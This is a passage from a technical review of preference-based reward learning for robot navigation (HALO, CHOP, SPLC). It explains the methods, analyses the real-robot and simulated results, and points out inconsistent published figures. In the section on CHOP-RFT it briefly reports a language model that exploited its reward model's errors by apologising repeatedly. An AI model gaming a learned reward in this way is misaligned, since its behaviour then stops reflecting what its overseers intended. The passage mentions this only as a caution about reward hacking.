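The model assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on the list. This assumption is doubtful when the list contains near-duplicates, such as neighbouring speeds and turning rates on a grid.

An alternative is to split each ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each. Zhu and colleagues proved that both approaches find the true reward with enough data, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that using the full ranking eventually gives more precise estimates. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that rankings carry more information than pairs but are more work for annotators. HALO avoids the extra work by computing each ranking from one driver's command and five answers. The proof therefore has little bearing on HALO, because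 it assumes that rankings are random draws that reflect the true reward.

The practical advantage of full rankings is also unproven. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model rank three to five images of a simulated robot arm, then trained policies on either the full rankings or the same rankings split into pairs. In nine matched comparisons with five training runs each, only one difference looked significant (a 26% success rate against 7% on a button-pressing task), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

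A ranking also cannot show whether one frame is better than another. As with pairs, only differences in reward within a frame count, so each frame can have its own arbitrary offset. This doesn't affect a planner that only compares actions in the current view. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards across frames, so the offsets could make a policy prefer some places to others for no reason.

HALO's training loss has three more terms, and two of them limit this problem. One pulls each reward towards its numerical preference score, with extra weight on large errors, and another penalizes large rewards of either sign. Their weights are small, at 0.05 and 0.01 against 1 for the ranking loss. The remaining term has a weight of 2 and keeps the rewards of different actions apart. For two actions that lie a distance x apart and whose rewards differ by y, it is

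$$\max(0,\; x - y/c) + \max(0,\; cy - x)$$

where c is a constant. If c is 1, the sum is simply the gap between two quantities: how far apart the actions are and how far apart their rewards are. The term therefore pushes the model to give the same small change of course about the same change in reward in an empty car park as beside a flight of steps. This should make the rewards more informative for choosing between actions, but it may also make it harder for the model to learn that a slight turn can be disastrous.

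### How the model scores an action from an image

The reward model takes a camera image and one candidate action. A pretrained image network, DINO-v2, divides the image into 256 patches and represents each as 384 numbers. The program calculates the path the action would produce and projects it onto the image as a black-and-white mask. A small network turns the mask into a weight for each patch, and the model combines the patches using these weights. A final small network converts the result into a single number, the reward.

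So the reward for a slight left depends mostly on what the image shows along a path to the left, such as a kerb, a person or open pavement. Unlike the simulated methods in the earlier sections, the calculation doesn't need distance measurements or a list of pedestrians' positions and velocities. It also leaves out the robot's destination, so a driver who turned left to reach the library produces the same label as one who turned left to avoid somebody, except to the extent that the annotator's answers correct for this.

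### Training a policy or guiding a planner

Because HALO's reward does not include the destination, Seneviratne and colleagues add hand-written terms for reaching it. To train a policy, they use

$$R = -\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\, d_{\text{goal}} + \theta_{\text{err}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{5}\, R_{\text{HALO}}$$

where d_goal is the distance to the goal at the end of the simulated path and θ_err is the difference between the robot's final heading and the desired one. Being a metre further from the goal costs 0.2, the same as losing one point of HALO reward. People's answers therefore shape which actions look safe or polite, but engineers still decide how much safety and politeness count against progress.

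The baseline is a hand-written reward with the same two goal terms. In place of the HALO reward, it penalizes being near obstacles (weight 1/8) and changing the command abruptly (weight 1). LiDAR, a sensor that times laser pulses, measures the distance to obstacles. The researchers trained policies on each reward with two of the offline algorithms described earlier, IQL and TD3-BC.

HALO can also work without a trained policy. The Dynamic Window Approach (DWA), a planner published in 1997, repeatedly simulates a range of speeds and turning rates over a short period and picks the command with the lowest cost. In this setup, it looks one second ahead and makes a new choice five times a second. The version with HALO chooses the action that minimizes

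$$J(a) = J_{\text{DWA}}(a) - \tfrac{1}{5}\, R_{\text{HALO}}(a)$$

where J_DWA covers distance to the goal, heading and smoothness but leaves out the usual obstacle cost. The learned reward is then the planner's only reason to avoid anything.

On sample frames, the trained policies were more cautious than the human drivers, who chose higher speeds or sharper turns. In one crowded scene, the driver of a legged robot turned right over a kerb and through a dense group of pedestrians. The policies went left, which avoided the crowd but took the robot slightly closer to the traffic lanes. Seneviratne and colleagues suggest that the drivers could see things outside the camera's view. That may explain some of the difference, and it also means that some recorded commands are poor guides for a robot that has only the image.

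### Ten runs per scene on a real robot

The test robot was a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot that does not appear in SCAND. It drove through three scenes with pedestrians: an outdoor area with a crosswalk, a pavement in low light, and an indoor hallway with glass walls. Each method had ten runs per scene, and a run counted as a success only if the robot reached the goal without colliding. The methods compared with HALO included *VANP* (2024), a camera-based method that uses past images, later actions and a picture of the goal to learn which parts of an image matter for navigation.

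| Method | Crosswalk | Low light | Glass hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO + IQL | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| HALO + TD3-BC | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| HALO + DWA | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Hand-written reward + IQL | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Hand-written reward + TD3-BC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DWA with LiDAR | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| VANP | 60% | 60% | No result |

HALO with IQL succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, more than any other method. Ordinary DWA, a classical planner, did about as well in the first two scenes, with 18 successes in 20 runs to HALO's 17. HALO's whole advantage over DWA comes from the hallway, where DWA drove into the glass after covering, on average, about a fifth of the length of the expert's path.

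Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlassGuard* that laser light can pass through glass or bounce off it at an angle, so the pane is missing from the robot's map. A camera can pick up frames and reflections. The difference of eight successes to none is too large to put down to chance, but all the runs took place in one hallway, and DWA, the LiDAR planner, would have been a stronger baseline with a map that included glass. Guo and colleagues make such a map by using a camera to find panes and adding them to the laser map, and their system covered 82% to 85% of the glass in nine large scenes.

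Comparing DWA with and without HALO is the most direct test of what the learned reward can replace, because both versions use the same kind of planner and differ mainly in how they avoid obstacles. With the HALO reward in place of the laser-based obstacle cost, DWA succeeded four fewer times across the first two scenes and four more times in the hallway, so both versions succeeded in 18 of 30 runs. That is a respectable result for a robot without LiDAR, but the laser-based version did at least as well where the laser worked.

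The difference between rewards is much larger for the trained policies. With IQL, the hand-written reward produced 6 successes in 30 runs, against 25 for HALO. However, the hand-written reward may have been a weak baseline. IQL with a hand-written reward did well in the simulated crowd of Chen, Fu and colleagues, so such a reward can work with IQL, at least when the robot has exact positions for everyone. The baseline's heavy penalty for changing commands, which the formula used with HALO lacks, may also have hurt its performance. The TD3-BC policy trained on the hand-written reward never succeeded. At the crosswalk it got stuck in a slight left turn and drove into the bushes, and in low light it kept heading for the kerb.

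None of the seven methods used a constant reward either, a check that is needed given Shin and colleagues' results. The check is especially important for HALO because its reward is highest near whatever the driver did, except where the annotators' answers change this. IQL with a constant reward would nearly imitate the recorded drivers, who were mostly careful. Some of HALO's success may therefore come from imitation rather than from the annotators' answers, and the tests cannot show how much.

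The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the reward. HALO with TD3-BC succeeded in only 9 of 30 runs, though it used the same learned reward as the IQL policy. At the crosswalk, the TD3-BC policy avoided the obstacles but failed to reach the goal in nine of ten runs. Evidently, a reward can judge single actions well without producing a policy that reaches the goal.

#### The claimed gain

Seneviratne and colleagues claim that HALO improves the success rate by at least 33.3% over the best vision-based methods. This figure compares HALO with VANP, not DWA, and comes from the crosswalk, where HALO with IQL succeeded in 80% of runs and VANP in 60%. The 33.3% is a relative gain; the absolute gain is 20 percentage points, or two runs out of ten, which could easily be due to chance.

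The HALO paper also claims that HALO's paths were at least 12.9% shorter and 26.6% closer to the expert's, as measured by the Fréchet distance. Both figures match the crosswalk results, but they come from different versions of HALO. The IQL policy produced the shorter path, while HALO with DWA had the Fréchet distance of 0.89 metres, compared with VANP's 1.22. The IQL policy's Fréchet distance at the crosswalk was 1.14 metres, about 6% lower than VANP's. In low light, it was less than half of VANP's.

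#### Safety and progress in the same number

A run counts as a success only if it has no collision, so HALO's high success rate is evidence of some safety. But without a separate collision rate, we can't tell whether the five failures of HALO with IQL were crashes or stops short of the goal, which are very different outcomes for people nearby. The tests also did not measure clearance.

The low-light results weakly suggest a trade-off between keeping away from pedestrians and reaching the goal efficiently. HALO with DWA kept a wide distance from pedestrians, even when it had to turn back towards the goal after passing them. It succeeded in 70% of runs, with paths averaging 31% longer than the expert's. The IQL policy took more direct routes and often passed closer to people, but it succeeded in 90% of runs with paths only 3% longer than the expert's. Both used the same learned reward, so the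 way a robot uses a reward can change how much room it leaves people. However, the difference in success is again only two runs, and the comparison of distances from people is based on descriptions, not measurements.

The Fréchet distance measures how far a robot's path is from the human expert's, not how considerate the robot is, so a robot that gives people more room than the expert did scores worse. HALO with DWA gave people more room in this scene, but its distance from the expert's path was 1.57 metres, compared with 0.76 for the IQL policy.

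### Where HALO fails

Seneviratne and colleagues report several failures of HALO, including that the robot sometimes steers around an obstacle and then turns back into it once the obstacle has left the camera's view. The reward model scores only the current image, so an obstacle beside the robot but outside the frame does not affect the reward. By the time the obstacle reappears, it may be too late to change course. LiDAR that scans all around the robot would help, as would a memory of recent images.

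The policy also seems not to account for the robot's width. The training data come from robots of different sizes, and a gap wide enough for a Jackal may be too narrow for a Husky. The narrow view makes this worse, and the method struggles most in tight turns. Although the policy transferred successfully to a new robot, it learned from other robots' drives only what a passable route looks like, not how much space the new robot needs.

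Changes in light can make the robot hit obstacles that it previously avoided in the same place. This is compatible with its 90% success rate in the low-light scene, because a policy can handle one lighting condition and still fail when the light changes. Ten runs in each scene would not show how often such failures happen.

Saved versions of the model also had different strengths, with one better outdoors and another better at avoiding people indoors. The researchers could not identify these strengths until they ran the versions on the robot, and when a model failed to avoid an obstacle, they often could not find out why. Each retrained version therefore needs its own driving tests, even if its training loss is low.

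## CHOP: human comparisons of alternative paths through the same scene

A recorded drive shows only the path the driver took, which may not have been the best one. The driver may not even have intended it, since joysticks are imprecise and robots respond with a delay. A policy trained to copy recordings learns the wobbles and late swerves along with the good judgement.

Copying human drivers can still produce decent behaviour. Karnan and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the SCAND drivers and tested it on a Spot robot with 14 people, who stood in its way or walked towards it. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how safe they felt at an average of 4.71, compared with 2.89 for move_base, a standard planner that makes no special allowance for people. But each test involved only one person in an indoor space, and Karnan and colleagues expect harder situations to need better algorithms.

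*CHOP*, from the group that developed HALO, uses the same recordings, but Seneviratne and colleagues generated other paths the robot could have taken from the same spot and had people compare them. These paths are called counterfactual trajectories because the robot never drove them.

*CREStE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea earlier. People marked paths that the robot should not take, to show what matters in difficult scenes. A program learned a map of rewards from these bad examples and good ones from drivers, and a planner used the map to choose a route. On city routes up to 2 kilometres long, the robot needed 70% fewer human interventions per mission than with existing methods. In CHOP, people instead compare paths with one another, and their labels change the navigation policy itself.

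### Four paths and six comparisons

Each camera image comes with four candidate paths. One is the path the driver took, and two are copies of it rotated left and right by random angles. For the fourth, an annotator indicates whether the robot should keep further left, further right or neither. The program then generates a longer or shorter path on the chosen side. If the annotator had no preference, it generates a longer or shorter version of the driver's path.

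Annotators saw the four paths in all six possible pairs, each drawn onto the image, and chose the path in each pair that was safer or more appropriate, considering obstacles, nearby people and progress towards the goal. They could also answer "both bad" or "no preference", and Seneviratne and colleagues left those answers out of the training data. There were eight annotators, and each image was judged independently by two of them.

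The dataset has 187,920 images and 1,127,520 comparisons, about 750 times as many as FAPL's raters made. It contains less information than its size suggests. There are exactly six images for every second of SCAND's 8.7 hours, and a robot at walking pace moves about 25 centimetres in a sixth of a second, so many labels repeat a judgement about almost the same scene. There are also exactly six comparisons per image, so the total must include those that the researchers left out. If both annotators answered every question about an image, each of the eight people gave about 280,000 answers. That would take 235 hours at three seconds per answer, so they probably didn't think for long about any one pair.

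The annotators agreed 79.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A kappa of 0.72 is high for a matter of taste, but the two figures are consistent only if chance agreement is about 26%, as it would be with four roughly equally common answers. The figures may describe agreement on which of the four paths was best, or on all four possible answers to a comparison. They can't describe agreement on which of two paths was better, because chance agreement would then be about 50% and kappa about 0.59.

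The fixed recipe for generating candidate paths also makes many comparisons easy. If the original path runs straight between two walls, a rotated copy leads into one of them and is easy to reject. Active query selection, as in FAPL, would avoid many such comparisons, and *CRED* (2026) extends it to select the environment as well as the pair of paths. But active selection requires a current estimate of the person's preferences, whereas CHOP's annotators could work through the recordings in any order.

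Nobody knows what would have happened on a path the robot did not take, so CHOP's annotators also had to imagine people's reactions from a still image. If the robot had gone left, for example, a pedestrian might have stepped aside or stopped. Tests of driving models have the same problem. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes moving a vehicle onto a counterfactual path while everyone else continues exactly as recorded.

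### Copying the winning path

CHOP-SFT is the simpler of the two ways to use the labels. It uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing network further on examples to copy. CHOP-SFT counts how many comparisons each candidate path won and trains the policy to reproduce the one with the most wins. The loss is the squared distance between the policy's path and the winning path.

Seneviratne and colleagues applied this to three existing policies, GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA. Each takes camera images and a goal, and produces a short path as a series of points on the ground, called waypoints. GNM and ViNT are fairly small networks trained on recordings of many different robots. OmniVLA can take its goal as text, an image or a position. It has 7.5 billion parameters, so the researchers trained only about 3% of its weights.

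As a baseline, CHOP also fine-tunes each policy on the recorded paths. The baseline starts from the same network and uses the same images as CHOP-SFT, and differs only in which path the policy learns to copy. This makes the comparison better controlled than most between learned and hand-written rewards. If CHOP-SFT does better, the choice of path is the likely reason.

Reducing six comparisons to one winner loses information. A path that narrowly beat a good alternative counts the same as one that was the only way to avoid a crash. The rule for ties is also questionable. It favors the path generated from the annotator's left-or-right answer, then the recorded path. Taken literally, if annotators rejected all four paths as bad in every comparison, all four would tie with no wins, and the policy would learn to copy the path generated from the left-or-right answer.

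Squared distance causes another problem when there are two good ways around an obstacle. Suppose the winning path passes a person on the left in half of a set of similar images and on the right in the other half. The path with the smallest average squared distance to both runs straight at the person. A reward model can in principle avoid this by giving both detours a high score and the path between them a low one.

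### Learning a reward and optimising against it

CHOP-RFT uses all the usable comparisons. A reward model takes an image and a path and outputs a single number, and it is trained on people's choices with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. For each waypoint, the model uses the waypoint's position to predict a spot in the image, then samples image features at 16 points around it. The model isn't given the image location of points on the ground, so it has to learn this from the comparisons. A version that could use the whole image for every waypoint was less accurate on validation data (84.6% compared with 87.7%), although the researchers trained each version only once.

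On 25 recordings not used in training, the chosen model gave the higher score to the path people preferred in 83.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from the image, because every version tested took the image as input. A model that simply gave low scores to paths at odd angles might also do quite well, given how the rotated candidates are generated. Testing a reward model that takes only the path as input would show how much the image adds.

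The policy then learns to produce paths that the reward model scores highly. The objective is to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-R(I, \tau_\theta) + R(I, \tau_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\, d(\tau_\theta, \tau_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where I is the image, τ_θ is the path from the policy in training, τ_ref is the path from a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, and R is the learned reward. The middle term doesn't depend on the policy in training and so has no effect on learning. It only makes the first two terms easy to read as the improvement over the pretrained policy, with the sign reversed. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained path:

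$$d(\tau, \tau') = \frac{1}{2K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert p_k - p'_k \rVert^2$$

Here K is the number of waypoints, and p_k and p′_k are the positions of waypoint k on the two paths.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pretrained path passes close to a person and has a reward of 0.2. Shifting every waypoint half a metre to the right raises the reward to 1.2, and shifting it a full metre raises it to 1.5. The value of d is 0.125 for the half-metre shift and 0.5 for the full-metre shift. With β = 2, the half-metre shift has a loss of −1.0 + 0.25 = −0.75 and the full-metre shift has a loss of −1.3 + 1.0 = −0.3, so the smaller shift is better. With β = 0.2, the losses are −0.975 and −1.2, so the larger shift is better.

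The penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable for inputs similar to its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, for language models, that a policy that only maximises a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model trained against it kept apologising, and training collapsed. CHOP's reward model was trained on only four kinds of path per image, so it may give a high score to a strange path that no annotator judged.

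For language models, the usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. CHOP's policies produce a single path rather than a distribution, but its penalty, d, is closely related. If each waypoint is treated as the centre of a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each direction, the divergence between two waypoints is half their squared distance, and d is the average over the path.

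The penalty slows improvement. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image generation, points out that it can hold back real performance as well as the learned score. The penalty is useful even without a learned reward. *NavCMPO* (2026) adapts a navigation policy in simulation using a reward designed by engineers, and penalises departures from a frozen policy's paths so that the robot keeps the skills it learned earlier.

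CHOP-RFT's reward model, like HALO's, doesn't receive the goal, even though annotators considered progress when they compared paths. The policy keeps heading for its goal because of its earlier training and the penalty for departing from that training. The penalty's weight β therefore helps set the balance between safety and reaching the goal, much as the hand-written goal terms do in HALO.

CHOP-RFT also involves no trial and error. Because the reward model is a neural network, training can calculate directly how to move each waypoint to raise the score, and adjust the policy to match. This is fast and puts nobody at risk. But the reward covers only one short path in one image, so the policy never learns from the consequences of its choices, such as getting stuck behind a pillar ten seconds later.

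### Tests on recorded images

Seneviratne and colleagues first tested the policies on the images from the 25 held-out recordings. A near-collision is a predicted path that comes within one robot width of an obstacle. Deviation is the average distance from the path people preferred. They measured the distances to obstacles with laser scans, although the policies used only cameras.

| Policy | Training | Near-collisions | Deviation | Clearance |
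|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | Recorded paths | 5,529 | 1.95 m | 2.16 m |
| GNM | CHOP-SFT | 2,219 | 0.81 m | 2.99 m |
| GNM | CHOP-RFT | 2,156 | 0.80 m | 3.03 m |
| ViNT | Recorded paths | 5,192 | 1.81 m | 2.25 m |
| ViNT | CHOP-SFT | 3,848 | 1.32 m | 2.51 m |
| ViNT | CHOP-RFT | 3,497 | 0.89 m | 2.60 m |
| OmniVLA | Recorded paths | 2,453 | 0.63 m | 2.76 m |
| OmniVLA | CHOP-SFT | 897 | 0.32 m | 3.03 m |
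| OmniVLA | CHOP-RFT | 845 | 0.31 m | 3.16 m |

CHOP-SFT reduced near-collisions by about 60% for GNM and OmniVLA and by 26% for ViNT. CHOP-RFT reduced them a little further for all three. The choice of starting policy mattered about as much, since OmniVLA trained on recorded paths had fewer near-collisions than ViNT did with either version of CHOP.

The deviation figures favour CHOP-SFT over the baseline by design. They measure the distance from exactly the kind of path that CHOP-SFT learned to copy, while the baseline learned to copy the driver and loses points whenever annotators preferred something else. They also partly reflect how well each policy imitates anything. All three baselines learned from the same recorded paths, yet their deviations range from 0.63 to 1.95 metres, which differences between drivers and annotators can hardly explain. (Differences in how far ahead the policies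 plan may account for some of it.)

CHOP-RFT's result is more informative because that version never had the preferred path as a target. Its paths were still as close to the preferred path as CHOP-SFT's with GNM and OmniVLA, and considerably closer with ViNT. This suggests that the reward model captured much of what annotators preferred, and that the policies optimised against it did not exploit its errors on a large scale.

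None of the three measures shows whether a path leads to the goal, which can only be tested by driving a robot. A model could therefore score well on them while being too cautious. In sample frames from a hallway and a crowded walkway, GNM and OmniVLA kept further to the side of pedestrians after training on preferred paths, but they also sometimes slowed down or stopped, which may be excessive caution. The scans also capture a single moment, so a path counts as clear even if someone is about to walk across it.

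### 135 runs on a four-legged robot

The researchers then tested all nine policies on a Ghost Robotics Vision60, a four-legged robot, in three indoor scenes. The first was an open area where a pedestrian walked towards the robot and blocked the direct route. The second was a corridor with glass walls and pillars, where people approached from either side. The third was a narrow passage between rows of desks, where the robot met two people one after the other. Each policy had five runs per scene. The software that turned waypoints into movement had no obstacle avoidance, so only the policy could steer the robot around people and furniture.

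Mean success rose from 20% (9 of 45 runs) for the baselines to 48.9% (22 runs) with CHOP-SFT and 55.6% (25 runs) with CHOP-RFT. The table's three scene columns show successes out of five runs, and the last column gives total collisions and interventions over 15 runs, calculated from the published averages.

| Policy | Training | Open area | Glass corridor | Desks | Collisions and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
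| GNM | Recorded paths | 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GNM | CHOP-SFT | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| GNM | CHOP-RFT | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 or 8 |
| ViNT | Recorded paths | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| ViNT | CHOP-SFT | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| ViNT | CHOP-RFT | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OmniVLA | Recorded paths | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| OmniVLA | CHOP-SFT | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| OmniVLA | CHOP-RFT | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A run counts as a success if the robot gets within half a metre of the goal, even if there is a collision or intervention on the way. For example, all five runs of OmniVLA with CHOP-RFT in the glass corridor counted as successes, although one collision or intervention occurred. The success rates are therefore not comparable with HALO's, which count only runs without a collision.

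The robot became both safer and more likely to reach its goal. Collisions and interventions fell from 43 for the baselines to 24 with CHOP-SFT and 9 or 10 with CHOP-RFT. But each scene had only five runs, so a single run changes a success rate by 20 percentage points. The improvement was also uneven. Of the 13 successes that CHOP-SFT added, five came from OmniVLA in the scene between the desks, where it previously had none.

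ViNT hardly benefited from CHOP-SFT. It had one more success than its baseline, but one more collision or intervention. Collisions and interventions fell to zero in the open area but rose from 5 to 9 in the corridor and from 4 to 6 between the desks, and the robot covered less of the route in both of those places. The sample frames are similarly mixed, with some of ViNT's paths avoiding people and others steering into them.

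With CHOP-RFT, the same policy had no collisions or interventions, but it reached the goal in only 4 of 15 runs, compared with 2 for its baseline. Safety therefore improved a lot, but goal-reaching improved only a little. Some of the 11 failed runs came close, since in the open area the robot covered 92% of the route on average and reached the goal once.

ViNT also accounts for the whole difference between the two versions of CHOP in collisions and interventions. With GNM the two versions are about equal, and OmniVLA had one more with CHOP-RFT than with CHOP-SFT. In successes, CHOP-RFT leads by only three runs out of 45. These results do not yet show that learning a reward generally works better on a real robot than copying the winning path, even though the offline results also slightly favor learning a reward.

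In the open area, OmniVLA shows the opposite pattern from ViNT. Its baseline had the best safety record of the three OmniVLA versions, with no collisions or interventions, but it never reached the goal and covered only about a quarter of the route. CHOP-SFT reached the goal once and CHOP-RFT twice, each with one collision or intervention. A robot that drives towards an approaching pedestrian has more opportunities to collide or need intervention, so a more useful policy can have slightly more collisions.

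#### Entries that do not add up

In the published results for OmniVLA with CHOP-RFT in the open area, either the success rate of 40% or the average path completion of 0.20 must be wrong. Two successful runs out of five would bring the average path completion to about 0.40 even if the other three runs never left the start. The path completion may have been miscopied, since the neighbouring entry for collisions is also 0.20. Seneviratne and colleagues report that CHOP-RFT improved path completion by 42.9% on average, a figure that includes the 0.20. If the success rate is right, the true improvement is about 47% or more.

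Another entry lists an average of 1.10 collisions and interventions per run for GNM with CHOP-RFT in the glass corridor. An average over five runs must be a multiple of 0.2, so the total was probably 5 or 6. Neither error changes the overall result much.

Clearance rose by 6.8% on average with CHOP-SFT and 16.0% with CHOP-RFT, but these figures are harder to interpret. In the open area, ViNT's baseline had one collision or intervention per run and an average minimum clearance of 4.19 metres. A collision would make a run's minimum clearance zero, so either people stopped the robot while it was still several metres from any obstacle, or the figure is not the smallest distance during a run.

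#### Missing comparisons

Neither set of tests includes the pretrained policies before fine-tuning. This omission matters little for CHOP-SFT, which differs from its baseline only in the path it copies. But CHOP-RFT never imitates the SCAND drivers, so some of its lead could be because imitating them made the baselines worse.

It is also unclear how many of the million comparisons were necessary. Annotators gave seven answers per image, one about which side to favour and six comparing paths. The first answer alone determines the fourth path, which wins all ties, so fine-tuning directly on that path would require only a seventh of the answers. A program could also use the laser scans, without annotators, to pick the candidate that stays furthest from obstacles while still making progress. Training a policy on those choices would show how much of CHOP's gain depends on human judgement.

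## Preference labels written by rules instead of people

SPLC, which Chen, Fu and colleagues published in July 2026, replaces all human labellers with a program. The program compares two recorded segments of a simulated drive and assigns a preference label using a short rule. It labels 2,000 pairs of 15-step segments from the room with six pedestrians. The rule uses the positions of the robot and everyone else at each step, which a simulator provides automatically. Training then proceeds as if people had written the labels.

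### How the rule labels a pair

The rule looks for collisions first. If the robot collided in only one of the two segments, the other segment gets 0.9 and the one with the collision gets 0.1. If both segments contain a collision, or neither does, the segment with more progress towards the goal gets about 0.7 and the other about 0.3. Time spent too close to people then shifts these two numbers a little. If segment A made more progress than segment B, A gets 0.7 − α and B gets 0.3 + α, where

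$$\alpha = 0.1 \tanh\left(\frac{c_A - c_B}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}\right)$$

Here c_A and c_B are the risks of the two segments, c_max − c_min is the range of risk, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A segment's risk depends on how long the robot was too close to people.

Suppose A made more progress, but its risk is higher by half the range. Since tanh(0.5) is about 0.46, the shift is about 0.046 and the label is 0.654 to 0.346, which still favors A, but less strongly than it would on progress alone. If A's risk had been lower by the same amount, the label would be 0.746 to 0.254.

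Because tanh stays below 1, the shift stays below 0.1, and the segment with more progress always gets more than 0.6. Closeness to people therefore decides the winner only when both segments made exactly the same progress. The rule ranks avoiding a collision first, progress second and keeping a distance from people third.

The exact label values matter because the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label, so each label sets a target for the difference between the two segments' scores.

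| Situation | Label for A and B | Target score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only B contains a collision | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.20 |
| A made more progress, equal risk | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.85 |
| A made more progress, risk higher by half the range | 0.654 and 0.346 | 0.64 |
| Equal progress, equal risk | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The rule gives the segment with more progress the same 0.7 whether it is ahead by a centimetre or by two metres. If the robot hit someone in both segments, the rule labels the one in which it got further as preferred.

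The ranking holds for every label, but not necessarily for the reward that the network learns from all of them. For example, suppose segment A made more progress than half of the other segments, but its risk is higher than theirs by half the range. Segment B made more progress than 45% of the others and has no extra risk. The label comparing A with B favours A, but A's labels against the others average 0.454, while B's average 0.48. When every segment is compared with every other, the Bradley-Terry model gives the higher score to the segment with the higher average, which is B. A reward learned from these labels can therefore favour a lower-risk segment over one that made slightly more progress. How large that difference in progress can be depends on the 0.7 and the 0.1 that the engineers chose.

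Collisions may determine only a few of the labels. If a run ends when the robot hits someone, only a segment that includes the run's last step can contain a collision. In these recordings, 23.6% of runs end in a collision. If runs last 50 steps (an assumed figure) and segments are drawn at random, the collision rule would determine the labels for about 26 of the 2,000 pairs, and progress and closeness would determine the rest.

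### From labels to rewards

A label covers a whole segment, but the learning algorithm needs a reward for every step. SPLC uses a network called a preference transformer to assign these rewards. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Preference Transformer* because they doubted the common assumptions that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, and that people give every step equal weight. An early event can change how a viewer sees the rest of the segment, and one striking moment can outweigh everything else.

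The network has two parts. One reads the segment in order and gives each step t a reward r_t that depends on that step and the steps before it. The other looks at the whole segment at once and gives each step an importance weight w_t. The segment's score is

$$s = \sum_{t} w_t\, r_t$$

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose 14 steps of a segment have a reward of 1 and the last step, a collision, has −9. With equal weights the score is 0.33. If half of the total weight falls on the collision, the score is −4, and the segment will lose to almost any segment without a collision. In Kim and colleagues' tests with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards its goal or flipped over.

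After training, the network assigns a reward to every step in the recordings, and the offline algorithm learns only from these rewards, not from the importance weights. The policy could therefore learn less from collisions, because the network can fit a preference label partly by giving a collision a large weight instead of a very low reward.

### Results with three algorithms

Chen, Fu and colleagues trained policies with each of the three offline algorithms on four rewards and tested each policy in 500 cases. The hand-written reward comes from earlier work on crowd navigation. The human-label reward is based on NaviSTAR, and the corrupted-label reward uses a method designed to tolerate wrong labels.

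| Algorithm | Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Hand-written | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 11.95 s |
| IQL | Human-label | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 11.10 s |
| IQL | Corrupted-label | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 11.06 s |
| IQL | SPLC | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 11.37 s |
| CQL | Hand-written | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 11.05 s |
| CQL | Human-label | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 10.86 s |
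| CQL | Corrupted-label | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 10.75 s |
| CQL | SPLC | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 11.18 s |
| TD3-BC | Hand-written | 82.4% | 13.0% | 4.6% | 13.70 s |
| TD3-BC | Human-label | 62.2% | 7.0% | 30.8% | 16.74 s |
| TD3-BC | Corrupted-label | 79.0% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 14.63 s |
| TD3-BC | SPLC | 90.6% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 11.90 s |

SPLC has the highest success rate with all three algorithms. Its lead over the hand-written reward ranges from 1.2 percentage points with IQL, a difference of six runs that could be chance, to 59 points with CQL. The main finding may be that SPLC's success rate depends little on the algorithm. It stays between 90.6% and 95.4%, while the hand-written reward's success rate ranges from 36.4% to 93.4%.

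SPLC does not improve on every metric with IQL or perform best on every metric with TD3-BC, contrary to the paper's claims. With IQL, the robot arrived about 0.3 seconds sooner under the human-label and corrupted-label rewards than under SPLC, and all three learned rewards tied at zero timeouts. With TD3-BC, the human-label reward led to slightly fewer collisions than SPLC (7.0% against 7.4%). With CQL, SPLC was the slowest of the four, by less than half a second.

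CQL's 63.6% collision rate with the hand-written reward is strange because the rate in the recordings was only 23.6%. IQL had a 6.2% collision rate with the same reward, so the problem lies in combining that reward with CQL. Chen, Fu and colleagues blame CQL's conservativeness together with bias in the reward. For TD3-BC, they suggest that the hand-written reward doesn't differ enough between good and bad behaviour. If so, rescaling the reward alone might close some of the gap with SPLC.

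#### Fewer collisions, many more timeouts

The TD3-BC results show the clearest trade-off between safety and reaching the goal. With the human-label reward instead of the hand-written one, the robot had 30 fewer collisions in 500 runs, but it timed out 131 more times and so reached its goal 101 fewer times.

The collision rate also makes the cautious robot look better than it is. The rate fell by 46%, but a user who needs a certain number of deliveries will care about collisions per arrival. The human-label reward led to 11 collisions per 100 arrivals, 29% fewer than the 16 with the hand-written reward. SPLC did better than both, with 8.

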